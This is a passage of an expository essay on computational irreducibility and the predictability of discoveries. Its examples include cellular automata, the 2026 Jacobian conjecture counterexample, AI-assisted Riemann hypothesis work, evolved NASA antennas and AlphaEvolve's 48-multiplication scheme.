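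Results of this kind depend heavily on the rule. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies "freezing" automata, whose cells can change state in only one direction. One-dimensional freezing automata are all easy to predict in parallel, but the paper builds a two-dimensional automaton from one of them and proves that predicting it is P-complete.

### One program for every case

All of these theorems are about programs that must handle a whole family of cases, such as every n or every starting row. They don't apply to a single case, because for any one output there is a program that prints it, as "print 11010111" does for row 7 of Rule 110. Writing such a program requires already knowing the output, but its existence means that no theorem of this kind could show that a particular row or proof was impossible to reach quickly.

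The Collatz problem also shows that a result about a family of problems may not hold for each member. In 1972 the mathematician John Conway showed that generalized versions of the problem can imitate any Turing machine, so no program can settle all of them. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) notes that this doesn't directly make the original problem undecidable, because it is only one member of the family. The paper tries 29 approaches without success and conjectures that the original is irreducible too. This is a conjecture because a problem can be hard for every known method without being provably hard.

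The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is also a single case, so irreducibility theorems can't establish how quickly somebody could have reached it. Such theorems could limit a predictor that has to handle every proof anyone might publish, because those proofs form a family of cases. But the limit would apply only to the hardest cases in the family, and the proofs that people publish may not be among them.

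### Predictions that are good enough

Tabatabaei Ghomi mainly argues that irreducibility rules out far less than some philosophers have supposed. Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman have used it to explain emergent phenomena, which are features of a whole system that seem impossible to predict from its parts. A formula gives a pendulum's position at any moment, but on their view nobody could ever say where the ball in a pinball machine will be without playing or simulating the game.

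Tabatabaei Ghomi answers that every available definition of irreducibility rules out only prediction that must cover all cases, extend over infinite time or be infinitely precise. Turing's halting result, for example, shows that no single program can handle every case, but it allows many programs that each handle a wide range of cases. Definitions based on running time compare programs as n grows without limit, but for realistic values of n, a program with a worse growth rate can still be faster.

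No real forecast meets such standards, and forecasters grade predictions on a scale. Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines two weather forecasters who are both right on six days out of ten. One always claims to be 60 percent sure and the other 90 percent. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst, the cautious one gets 0.48 and the bold one 0.66. Log loss is also graded, and their scores would be about 0.97 and 1.42 bits a day. Someone who said 50 percent every day would get exactly 1 bit, a lower loss than the bold forecaster's.

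Two physicists, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, found rough predictions for automata that look unpredictable in detail. Their method, called coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with a single cell, using a fixed recipe for which blocks count as a 1. They then look for a recipe and a second rule such that running the original rule for N steps and then shrinking the row always gives the same result as shrinking the row first and then running the second rule for one step.

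Rule 146, for example, looks random. If we group its cells into blocks of three and count a block as a 1 only if all three cells are 1s, the shorter row of blocks follows Rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbors were 1s. Under Rule 128, a solid stretch of 1s loses a cell from each end at every step until it disappears. So we can work out when a long stretch of 1s in Rule 146 will be gone while ignoring everything else the rule does.

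Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, report that they could coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules in this way, sometimes to automata with more than two cell values. The 16 they could not coarse-grain are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left and right or 0 and 1. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used larger blocks and found 56 new coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another, but they could not coarse-grain those 16 rules either, and nobody has proved that it is impossible.

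Rule 110 is one of the 240, but it coarse-grains to Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 immediately. This works because the sequence 01010 can't appear in Rule 110 after the starting row. If a block of five cells becomes a 1 only when it is 01010, the coarse-grained row is all 0s from then on. Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that this is trivial. The missing sequence would still help a predictor that reads a row from left to right. Whenever the last four cells are 0101, the next one must be a 1, so the predictor can give it a probability of 1 and incur no log loss on that cell without running the rule.

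Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has a better example, a universal automaton with 14 possible cell values whose designers left part of its rule table blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with "stay the same", they found a coarse version with four values in which no cell ever changes. This version represents only three kinds of lasting structure.

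*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes too far in concluding that irreducibility reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. Its example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but the gas as a whole obeys the simple law pV = nRT. That law relates pressure, volume and temperature, but it can't predict where a particular molecule will be.

Wolfram can accept the results on coarse-graining. In his March 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, he says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects we can say something about with limited effort, and that science mostly concentrates on these. Defenders can also answer the point about running times. Any Turing machine can be made faster by a constant factor, so the definitions deliberately ignore constant factors, and a small saving in time on short runs is not much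 of a shortcut.

For finds, their best reply is that some tasks need every detail to be right. A forecast of 14.5 degrees is good if the temperature turns out to be 14, but a proof with one false step is not yet a proof, and an exploit that overwrites the wrong part of memory will probably just crash the program. Anyone who needs a working find therefore ordinarily needs close to maximal precision. A predictor has an easier task, because it can save bits on the routine parts of a proof even if it fails to foresee the main idea.

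### From automata to optimizers

Even if a search is irreducible, an outsider may be able to work out what it will find. Suppose a program tries to factor the product of two large primes by testing numbers taken from the middle column of Rule 30, which looks random and has no known shortcut. Perhaps nobody can predict its millionth guess without running Rule 30 long enough to produce it. But anyone who factors the product by a better method knows what the program will find if it succeeds.

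The dictionary-order search for a proof is the opposite case. Its steps are predictable, since the billionth candidate is the billionth text in the ordering, but it is hard to predict where the search will stop. So whether a process has a shortcut is a separate question from whether a problem is hard.

The time needed to find the best solution is easy to confuse with the time needed to try every possible one. Tabatabaei Ghomi repeats an estimate that a computer using every atom in the universe would need 10^62 centuries to find the shortest round trip through 100 towns, but that is roughly how long it would take to try every route. With better methods, mathematicians have found a tour through 85,900 points and proved that none is shorter.

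Song and Grochow's work on coarse-graining is another example. For blocks of seven cells there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible coarse-graining recipes, and trying them all at one per millisecond would take about 10^28 years. Their program instead builds up a recipe one block at a time and abandons it as soon as it contradicts the rules. The search still covers every possibility, and it runs on a laptop. In one case the program needed at least 241,000 comparisons with its usual ways of choosing the next block, but only 60 when it happened to start with the block 1010101.

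Whether a better method always exists is, roughly, the P versus NP question. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time. It includes finding the factors of a number, and finding a proof of a given theorem within a given length. If P equals NP, a computer can also find the answers to all of these problems in polynomial time. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

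In his January 2026 essay *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram writes that half a century of work on P versus NP has brought almost no progress, and he proposes studying such questions empirically. The theorems about irreducibility can't settle P versus NP. Predicting Rule 110 is in P, so it counts as easy whether or not P equals NP, and a predictor with enough time could simply run the rule. The slow functions in the time hierarchy theorem need not have answers that are easy to check, as NP requires.

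Even a proof that P does not equal NP would show only that no single method quickly solves every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. It would not settle whether a particular proof could have been found quickly.

Irreducibility matters more directly when many different finds would do, as with the program that has fifty flaws. A clever method for finding flaws doesn't reveal which one a random-looking search will report first, so a predictor might have to retrace the search to be sure. But if the predictor knew all fifty flaws and gave each the same probability, its log loss on which one came first would be only about 5.6 bits, however long the search had taken.

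Needing as much time as a process is also different from having to contain a copy of it. According to *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), Krumm and Mueller call the second, stronger property computational sourcehood. Roughly, a process has it if anything that reproduces its behavior must contain a representation of the process with the same structure. The claim that a predictor has to search needs something closer to sourcehood than to irreducibility. Even sourcehood wouldn't be enough in the factoring example, because the better method gives the same final answer without representing Rule 30.

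Wolfram's essay on AI and science presents irreducibility as a hard limit on what AI can do. It divides scientific work into predicting what a system will do, explaining what it did, and discovering things with particular properties. The limit applies most clearly to prediction, since someone predicting Rule 30 can't switch to an easier rule. An optimizer searching for something with particular properties can often choose among candidates and favor those it can analyze. The arrangements that beat Erdős's grid come from number systems that mathematicians already knew how to reason about, and proving that these arrangements work didn't require predicting an irreducible process.

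## Proofs: the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann hypothesis

The formula that refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 has only sixteen terms, so anyone can read all of it and compare it with the condition it had to meet. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps and goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the refutation to 19 July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the formula. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about six weeks earlier.

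### A map that merges distant points

A polynomial map takes n numbers and returns n numbers, using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). We can undo it by subtracting the square of the second number from the first, so its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) and is also a polynomial map.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions near a point. To compute it, we fill a square table with the rate at which each output changes with each input, then take the table's determinant. The table for the example has the rows (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 everywhere. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map sends neighboring points to different places.

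Every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant. The Jacobian conjecture is the converse, that a constant, nonzero determinant guarantees a polynomial inverse. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. With more variables, the conjecture amounts to the claim that a polynomial map that never merges neighboring points never merges distant ones either. The inputs can be complex numbers, and the conjecture's condition would be weaker if it covered only real ones.

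Alpöge's map has three inputs and three outputs:

```
f1 = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f2 = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f3 = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point, every term is zero except the z in f1. For the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. This gives f1 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f2 = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and f3 = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The third point has the same z but the opposite x and y, which leaves f1 unchanged and reverses the signs of f2 and f3, so both remain zero.

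The determinant is −2 at every point. On the plane x = 0, this is easy to check by hand. There f3 changes only with x, at a rate of 2. f2 changes with y at a rate of 1 and doesn't change with z. f1 changes with y at a rate of 8y and with z at a rate of 1. The determinant is therefore 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2. Everywhere else, all the terms containing x, y or z cancel, which a computer algebra program can confirm. So the map sends different points to different outputs when they are close enough together, but it sends three distant points to the same output and therefore has no inverse. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

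### 1,329 equations

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao measured how unlikely the map looks by comparing the number of equations it must satisfy with the number of unknowns. The map's three outputs have degree at most 7, so their partial derivatives have degree at most 6. The determinant is a sum of products of three such derivatives, so it could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has C(21, 3) = 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. Each output has 120 coefficients, which gives 360 unknowns. Tao's post gives 1,299 equations and 120 unknowns, but the first figure is a slip and the second covers only one of the three outputs. The corrected count still has nearly four times as many equations as unknowns.

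Tao concluded that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map. The count doesn't show that solutions are rare, though. The 1,329 equations are far from independent, and the map (x + y⁷, y, z) satisfies all of them, as do infinitely many similar maps. The difficulty was that every solution anyone had written down had an inverse.

Mathematicians knew much about what a counterexample would look like. Stuart Wang had proved that its degree must be at least 3. Another theorem shows that a polynomial map that never merges two points has a polynomial inverse, so a counterexample had to merge some. Gao adds that it could do so only if some points escaped to infinity as others approached a limit. These results narrow the search but don't give any of the counterexample's coefficients.

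Specifying one of 120 possible products of x, y and z takes about 7 bits, and a whole-number coefficient from −3 to 12 takes another 4, so Alpöge's sixteen terms need at most about 175 bits. A predictor given only this format would have up to 2^175 candidates to choose from, and a computer could test any one of them in a moment.

### Explanations within days

Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, credits a geometric explanation of the map to Andy Jiang, who also used AI to find it and posted it as a comment one day after the announcement. On the same day, a mathematician named Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples.

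Tao's explanation starts by multiplying a linear form L = as + bt by a quadratic form Q = cs² + dst + et², where s and t are variables, to get a cubic form. A typical cubic is the product of three different linear forms, and any one of them can be L, with the product of the other two as Q. Three different pairs (L, Q) therefore have the same cubic as their product.

Doubling L and halving Q also leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes this trivial ambiguity by requiring the resultant of L and Q to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a factor, so this condition also ensures that they share none. A small change to the cubic then moves its factors only slightly, and we can still tell which one was L, so neighboring pairs have different products.

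Each pair has five coefficients. The condition on the resultant removes one degree of freedom, and Tao removes another by requiring the coefficient of s²t in the product to be 1. This leaves a three-dimensional set of pairs and three free coefficients in the cubic. To get a map of ordinary three-dimensional space, Tao had to label the pairs with three unrestricted numbers, using polynomial formulas that work in both directions. This set has such a labeling, although sets defined by two equations like these usually don't.

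Tao's labels make Alpöge's three points easier to understand. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) represents the cubic s²t − t³/4, which equals t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The x-coordinate of each point is the coefficient of s in L, so choosing t, s − t/2 or −(s + t/2) as L gives the points with x equal to 0, 1 and −1 respectively.

Tao verified by calculation that the labeling exists, but he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. The labeling would have failed if he had fixed the coefficient of s³ instead. In August, van Dobben de Bruyn proved a general theorem about when spaces of this kind are equivalent to ordinary space. Here, the theorem requires the condition on the cubic to define a plane that touches a particular curve, but not as closely as a plane can. This explains why some choices work and others don't. Van Dobben de Bruyn used no AI in writing the paper.

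On 23 July, David Speyer found a different picture, which Gao calls strikingly classical. It is based on the tangent lines of a curve in the plane. Two tangents of a parabola pass through any point outside it, and three tangents of the curve behind Alpöge's map pass through a typical point. A tangent line and a position γ along it determine a point of the plane, so the map from these pairs to points sends three inputs to a typical output. Its Jacobian determinant is 2γ, which is zero only on the curve itself, where γ = 0.

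The remaining task is to get rid of γ. Speyer's construction adds a third variable, x, and divides one output by γx and another by (γx)². In the determinant of the finished map, the resulting division by (γx)³ cancels a factor of γ³x³ and leaves a constant. A few conditions on the curve's coefficients ensure that the divisions leave no remainder. Together, the cancellation and these conditions explain the apparent coincidence Tao noted, that 1,329 coefficients vanish.

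Curves of higher degree give Gallagher's family. For every whole number d ≥ 3, the family contains a counterexample that sends d different points to a typical output. Alpöge's map belongs to the case d = 3.

### Van den Essen's simplest choices

Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how somebody could have found the counterexample without AI. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the fact that no output of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two nonconstant polynomials. A polynomial map is therefore a counterexample if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and one of its outputs factors this way.

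The simplest promising polynomial is x + x²y, which equals x(1 + xy). Its rates of change, 1 + 2xy and x², are never both zero, as the determinant condition requires. But it can't work in two variables, because a theorem by Arne Magnus rules out counterexamples in which one output has prime degree. Van den Essen therefore extended it to x + x²y + x³z and looked for two more outputs of the form a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d are polynomials in x and y.

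The determinant is then a quadratic in z, and van den Essen dealt with its coefficients one at a time. The coefficient of z² vanishes if b = u³ and d = xu², where u is almost any polynomial in x and y. To make the coefficient of z vanish, he took the simplest u that could work, 1 + λxy with λ a constant, and set a to y² times a quadratic in u and c to y times a quadratic in u. Making the last coefficient constant led to 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is λ = −2/3. Rescaling x, y and z turns the result into Alpöge's map.

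In one sense, a compact characterization of the map existed before July, because an object's time-bounded complexity doesn't depend on whether anybody knows the short program that prints it. Van den Essen's starting polynomial and his rule of preferring the simplest choice together give a short description of the map, and a mathematician who knows the algebra can work through it fairly quickly.

But a predictor would first need to find such a description, and van den Essen found his with the help of hindsight. Another former student, Stefan Maubach, had pointed out on the phone that the third output of Alpöge's map factors. All three of Alpöge's outputs are linear in z, and 1 + xy appears in two of them. Van den Essen also admits that he first thought it was too much to hope that x + x²y could extend to a counterexample in three variables. Someone who started from that polynomial without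 knowing the counterexample could reasonably have given up there.

His derivation contains about eight choices. If each had four reasonable alternatives (a number chosen only for illustration), the right sequence would be a 16-bit hint, one of 65,536 possibilities. Trying them all would take a person about 180 years at one a day, or a program about 46 days at one a minute. This number is far smaller than 2^175, but it counts only the choices along this one route. Before July, nobody knew that this was the route to explore or that a counterexample existed.

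The speed of the explanations suggests that the map belongs to a natural structure and is not an isolated accident. It is much weaker evidence of how hard the map was to find, because Jiang, Gallagher, Speyer, Tao and van den Essen all knew that the conjecture was false in dimension three and had a working example to analyze.

Mathematicians can now explain the three-dimensional counterexample in several ways, but they still don't know whether a two-dimensional one exists. Gao, in a revision of 4 November 2026, describes the conjecture in dimension two as still open and unaffected by the new counterexamples. T. T. Moh had verified it for maps of degree up to 100. Van den Essen's first polynomial fails in dimension two because 3 is prime, and Speyer's construction needs its third variable to cancel γ.

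### The Riemann hypothesis in August

Most mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, and many had proved theorems that depended on it. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number as input and which Bernhard Riemann connected to the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. Each point where the function is zero adds finer detail to the description of that distribution. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the vertical line where the real part of the input is 1/2.

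Someone who gave the Riemann hypothesis, say, a 95 percent chance of being true would have had a log loss of only 0.07 bits on learning that it was true, but could still have failed to predict the proof.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a partial result. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again. Over a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the problem. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's arguments. The two sessions output 31 million tokens.

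The hypothesis remained unproved, but Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Hugh Montgomery had introduced techniques for studying the zeros in 1973, but they assumed the hypothesis. In recent years Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, had made them work without that assumption. Claude combined their results with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

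The new step was an inequality that sets a minimum on the number of independent directions in a certain algebraic object. A simple inequality of this type says that if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least 10²/20 = 5 of them are nonzero. Zeros on the critical line contribute to Claude's object differently from zeros off it, so counting directions gives information about how many zeros are on the line.

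A hint to combine those papers would have been short, but the 650 failures show that the combination wasn't obvious, at least to this model. Claude also doubted at first that it could make progress. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned from training how difficult open problems are and how limited AI models are. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement.

Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the August techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* opened by saying that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Both statements concerned those techniques or the state of the problem at the time, so the November proof didn't contradict them. But they show that even informed people could see little of what was coming.

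Forecasts of the timing were also too cautious. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edges of the region where they can lie. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Tao called it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that humans and AI together might settle the full hypothesis by 2050. That forecast allowed for an earlier date, but few people would have taken it to mean the following month.

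### The proof in November

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The work took less than six weeks, according to *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had learned as many potentially useful tools as he could. This time he combined two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then took over much of the work and "far outpaced me near the finish line", Alpöge says in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Quanta's writer, Konstantin Kakaes, judges that the result, unlike other recent results from AI, seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise.

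The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. The limit on solutions gets stronger as the zeros repeat more often. If the polynomial has a zero repeated five times at every solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

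Repeated zeros are hard to imitate for whole numbers, because detecting them takes derivatives and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The proof replaces repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift partly substitutes for an extra repetition. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge picked this step as the most likely to astonish other mathematicians. He also recognized a weaker form of Stepanov's method in work that OpenAI had already published.

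Experts have struggled to reconstruct the route from his outline. Kakaes reports that the broad argument doesn't make sense to specialists, and that one of them took it seriously only because the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao writes that on a very early look the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a broad set of links between number theory and symmetric functions.

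Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, immediately began writing an explanation of the Riemann proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 164-page version from 21 November and a 265-page version from the next day. The longer version deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. An infinite family of related maps was known within a day of the Jacobian map's release, but the explanation of the Riemann proof is still unfinished.

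The proof's line count nevertheless fell by a factor of more than 200 in five days. Alpöge's version filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked and confirmed both the original and the 76,000-line version.

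Line counts are a crude measure, but a reduction this large shows that most of the original text was not needed to prove the theorem. Even a predictor that knew the main ideas would have had to guess many arbitrary details to reproduce the first version. Alpöge expects the argument to become simpler still.

### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another proposed proof. His *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) introduced Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo wrote without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading the draft closely for months. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before announcing anything.

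Masullo had started twelve years earlier, and the draft is 940 pages long. According to 凤凰网, it covers a wider class of functions than Alpöge and Claude's proof. *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), another report on the same site, outlines Masullo's approach, which begins with John Tate's doctoral thesis and André Weil's explicit formula. Tate's thesis expressed the zeta function through integrals, and Weil's formula equates a sum over primes with a sum over zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes turned Weil's formula into a trace formula, which concerns something like the sum of the diagonal entries of an infinite matrix, but his version worked for only finitely many primes at a time.

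To include all the primes, Masullo uses a Schauder basis, a sequence of functions from which every function in a given space can be built. He splits Connes's object prime by prime and argues that all but finitely many pieces contribute nothing, which leads back to a case Connes had already calculated. In the last and most unusual step, he measures the functions so coarsely that only zeros in a narrow strip around the line affect the formula, then narrows the strip. Masullo concludes in the draft that no zeros lie to the right of the line, and a known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out any to the left.

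Mathematicians have not accepted this proof. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes the update, and the news agency IANS (2026) reports Vakil's view that Masullo has to resolve the problems first. According to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post of 23 November that relays reporting by Scientific American, Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision". Any eventual proof may therefore differ a good deal from the published draft.

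### Which parts were predictable

A proof that Alpöge released on the same day as the Riemann proof was much easier to anticipate. He and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, showed that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, can break down after a finite time. Tao notes that the proof followed one of the paths specialists expected. It uses a computer to construct an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. An informed predictor could have considered this approach fairly likely, but would still have had to compute the approximate solution.

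A number theorist could also have reasonably guessed one ingredient of the Riemann proof. Weil's explicit formula, or an object derived from it, appears in the August result, Alpöge's outline and Masullo's draft. The formula ties the zeros directly to the primes, so a number theorist asked in July what a proof might use would very likely have mentioned it. They would have been much less likely to guess the long chain of theta lifts or Masullo's deliberately coarse way of measuring functions.

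The Jacobian counterexample was predictable in other respects. Before July, a specialist could have listed several properties that any counterexample must have, and an outsider who expected one to be found could reasonably have guessed that it would be small. The map that Alpöge announced does belong to the smallest case in Gallagher's family, but "smallest" is defined in terms of that family, which Gallagher published a day after the announcement.

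Little evidence suggests that independent searchers would have converged on the same map. Nobody is known to have found a counterexample independently before 19 July, and van den Essen reached Alpöge's map after studying it. Gao constructed counterexamples in four and five dimensions. For several of them, Gao proved that no polynomial change of coordinates gives Alpöge's or Gallagher's maps with extra coordinates added. A searcher who had started in four dimensions might have announced a quite different counterexample.

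Alpöge and Masullo both arrived at the Riemann hypothesis, but they had chosen it as their target, so their agreement is very weak evidence of how predictable a search is. Their routes would be better evidence, but the routes share little beyond Weil's formula.

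## Designs and inventions

Engineers can sometimes calculate the best performance a machine could have before anyone has designed it. Around 1920 the German physicist Albert Betz showed that no turbine in open wind can extract more than 59.3 percent of the energy in the air that would otherwise blow through the area its blades sweep. The Betz limit applies to turbines nobody had thought of in 1920, but it gives little information about how to design a good one.

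### What the Betz limit leaves open

A turbine takes energy from the wind by slowing it down. Suppose the air arrives at speed v and has slowed to bv well behind the turbine. Each kilogram of air then loses a share 1 − b² of its kinetic energy. But slowing the wind also makes some of it flow around the turbine. In Betz's model, the air crosses the blades at the average of the two speeds, so only a share (1 + b)/2 of the undisturbed flow gets through. The turbine therefore extracts a share ½(1 + b)(1 − b²) of the energy in the undisturbed flow. This share is largest when b = 1/3, where it equals ½ × 4/3 × 8/9 = 16/27, or 59.3 percent.

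Fisher's derivation of the sex ratio also represents each candidate by a single number between 0 and 1. The turbine formula depends only on b, so it gives the same result for two turbines with the same b, however many blades they have. Once engineers have chosen the number of blades, their cross-section and how fast the tips move relative to the wind, standard theory gives the ideal width and twist of the blade at each distance from the hub. But somebody still has to find a good cross-section, and builders usually give up a little efficiency to make a blade stronger, quieter or cheaper.

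### An antenna for three small satellites

Evolutionary algorithms designed a communication antenna for the three satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which launched on 22 March 2006. Each antenna had to receive at about 7.2 gigahertz, transmit at about 8.5 gigahertz, cover a wide range of directions and fit into a space about 15 centimeters across. Hornby, Globus and colleagues write that designing antennas by hand is slow and requires a lot of specialist knowledge.

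An evolutionary algorithm starts with random designs, scores each one, and makes altered copies of those that score well. The ST5 team scored bent wires by simulating how they would transmit and receive signals. SpaceNews reported that the first design took about 10 hours. At a thousand designs a second, a generous rate for such simulations, the program could have tried 36 million in that time. A wire with just six bends, each at one of a thousand possible positions, has 10^18 shapes, so the program could have tried only a tiny fraction of them.

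Lohn, Hornby and colleagues used two algorithms to evolve wire antennas for a spacecraft. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the algorithms scored designs differently and that only one allowed the wire to branch. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm because an evolved design can score well by exploiting a fault in the simulator. They compared these two antennas with a third, a four-wire helix that the mission's contractor designed by hand. Someone who had read the mission's requirements could have predicted roughly how all three would perform, but not which of the three shapes a given designer would arrive at.

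After a team had evolved an antenna with four symmetric arms for a set of NASA satellites, NASA changed the launch vehicle. This put the satellites into a much lower orbit and changed the antenna's requirements. *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) describes the replacement, a single wire that the team evolved within a month. A predictor that had learned from the first antenna would probably have expected four arms again.

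### Forty-eight multiplications

Unlike an antenna, which is hard to score exactly, a scheme for multiplying matrices either works or doesn't. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the school method of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

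Strassen multiplied sums of entries so that the unwanted terms cancel. Two of his seven products are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. When we add them, the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer.

For 56 years, nobody found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers that used fewer than 49 multiplications and also worked on blocks. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found one that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Each of the 48 products needs 16 coefficients for the first matrix, 16 for the second and 16 for its contribution to the answer, which makes 2,304 coefficients that must satisfy 16³ = 4,096 equations. As with the Jacobian counterexample, there are more equations than unknowns, a computer can check a candidate almost instantly, and the equations had been available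 for decades.

AlphaEvolve searched for a better program for finding the coefficients. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that starts from random coefficients and gradually adjusts them to reduce the errors. Language models proposed changes to this program. An evaluator ran each changed version from many random starts on matrices of several sizes, and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The best versions went into a database that supplied examples for the next round of proposals.

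The successful program resulted from 15 such changes. Among other things, they added random noise, occasionally replaced coefficients with random values, and penalized coefficients that were far from whole numbers or halves. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals from its language models, compared with millions for an earlier system. In this case, each proposal also started its own numerical searches.

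Predicting the record number of multiplications would have been much easier than predicting the scheme that achieved it. AlphaEvolve improved the records for 14 matrix sizes, seven of them by one multiplication, five by two and two by three. For 4 × 4 complex matrices, a predictor that knew a new record was coming and gave "one fewer" a probability of 1/2 would have had a log loss of 1 bit on the new record, 48. Writing out the scheme's 2,304 coefficients would take about 3,650 bits, even if each had to be −1, 0 or 1.

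Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) gave a much shorter description of the scheme in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. A group of 32 symmetries generates all 48 products from two of them, 32 from one and 16 from the other. The two starting products and four basic symmetries together have 288 coefficients, an eighth of the original number. Changing coordinates also let them replace the complex numbers with fractions. But they write that the origin of such symmetries remains unclear, so nobody could have used this description to derive the scheme without first guessing the right group.

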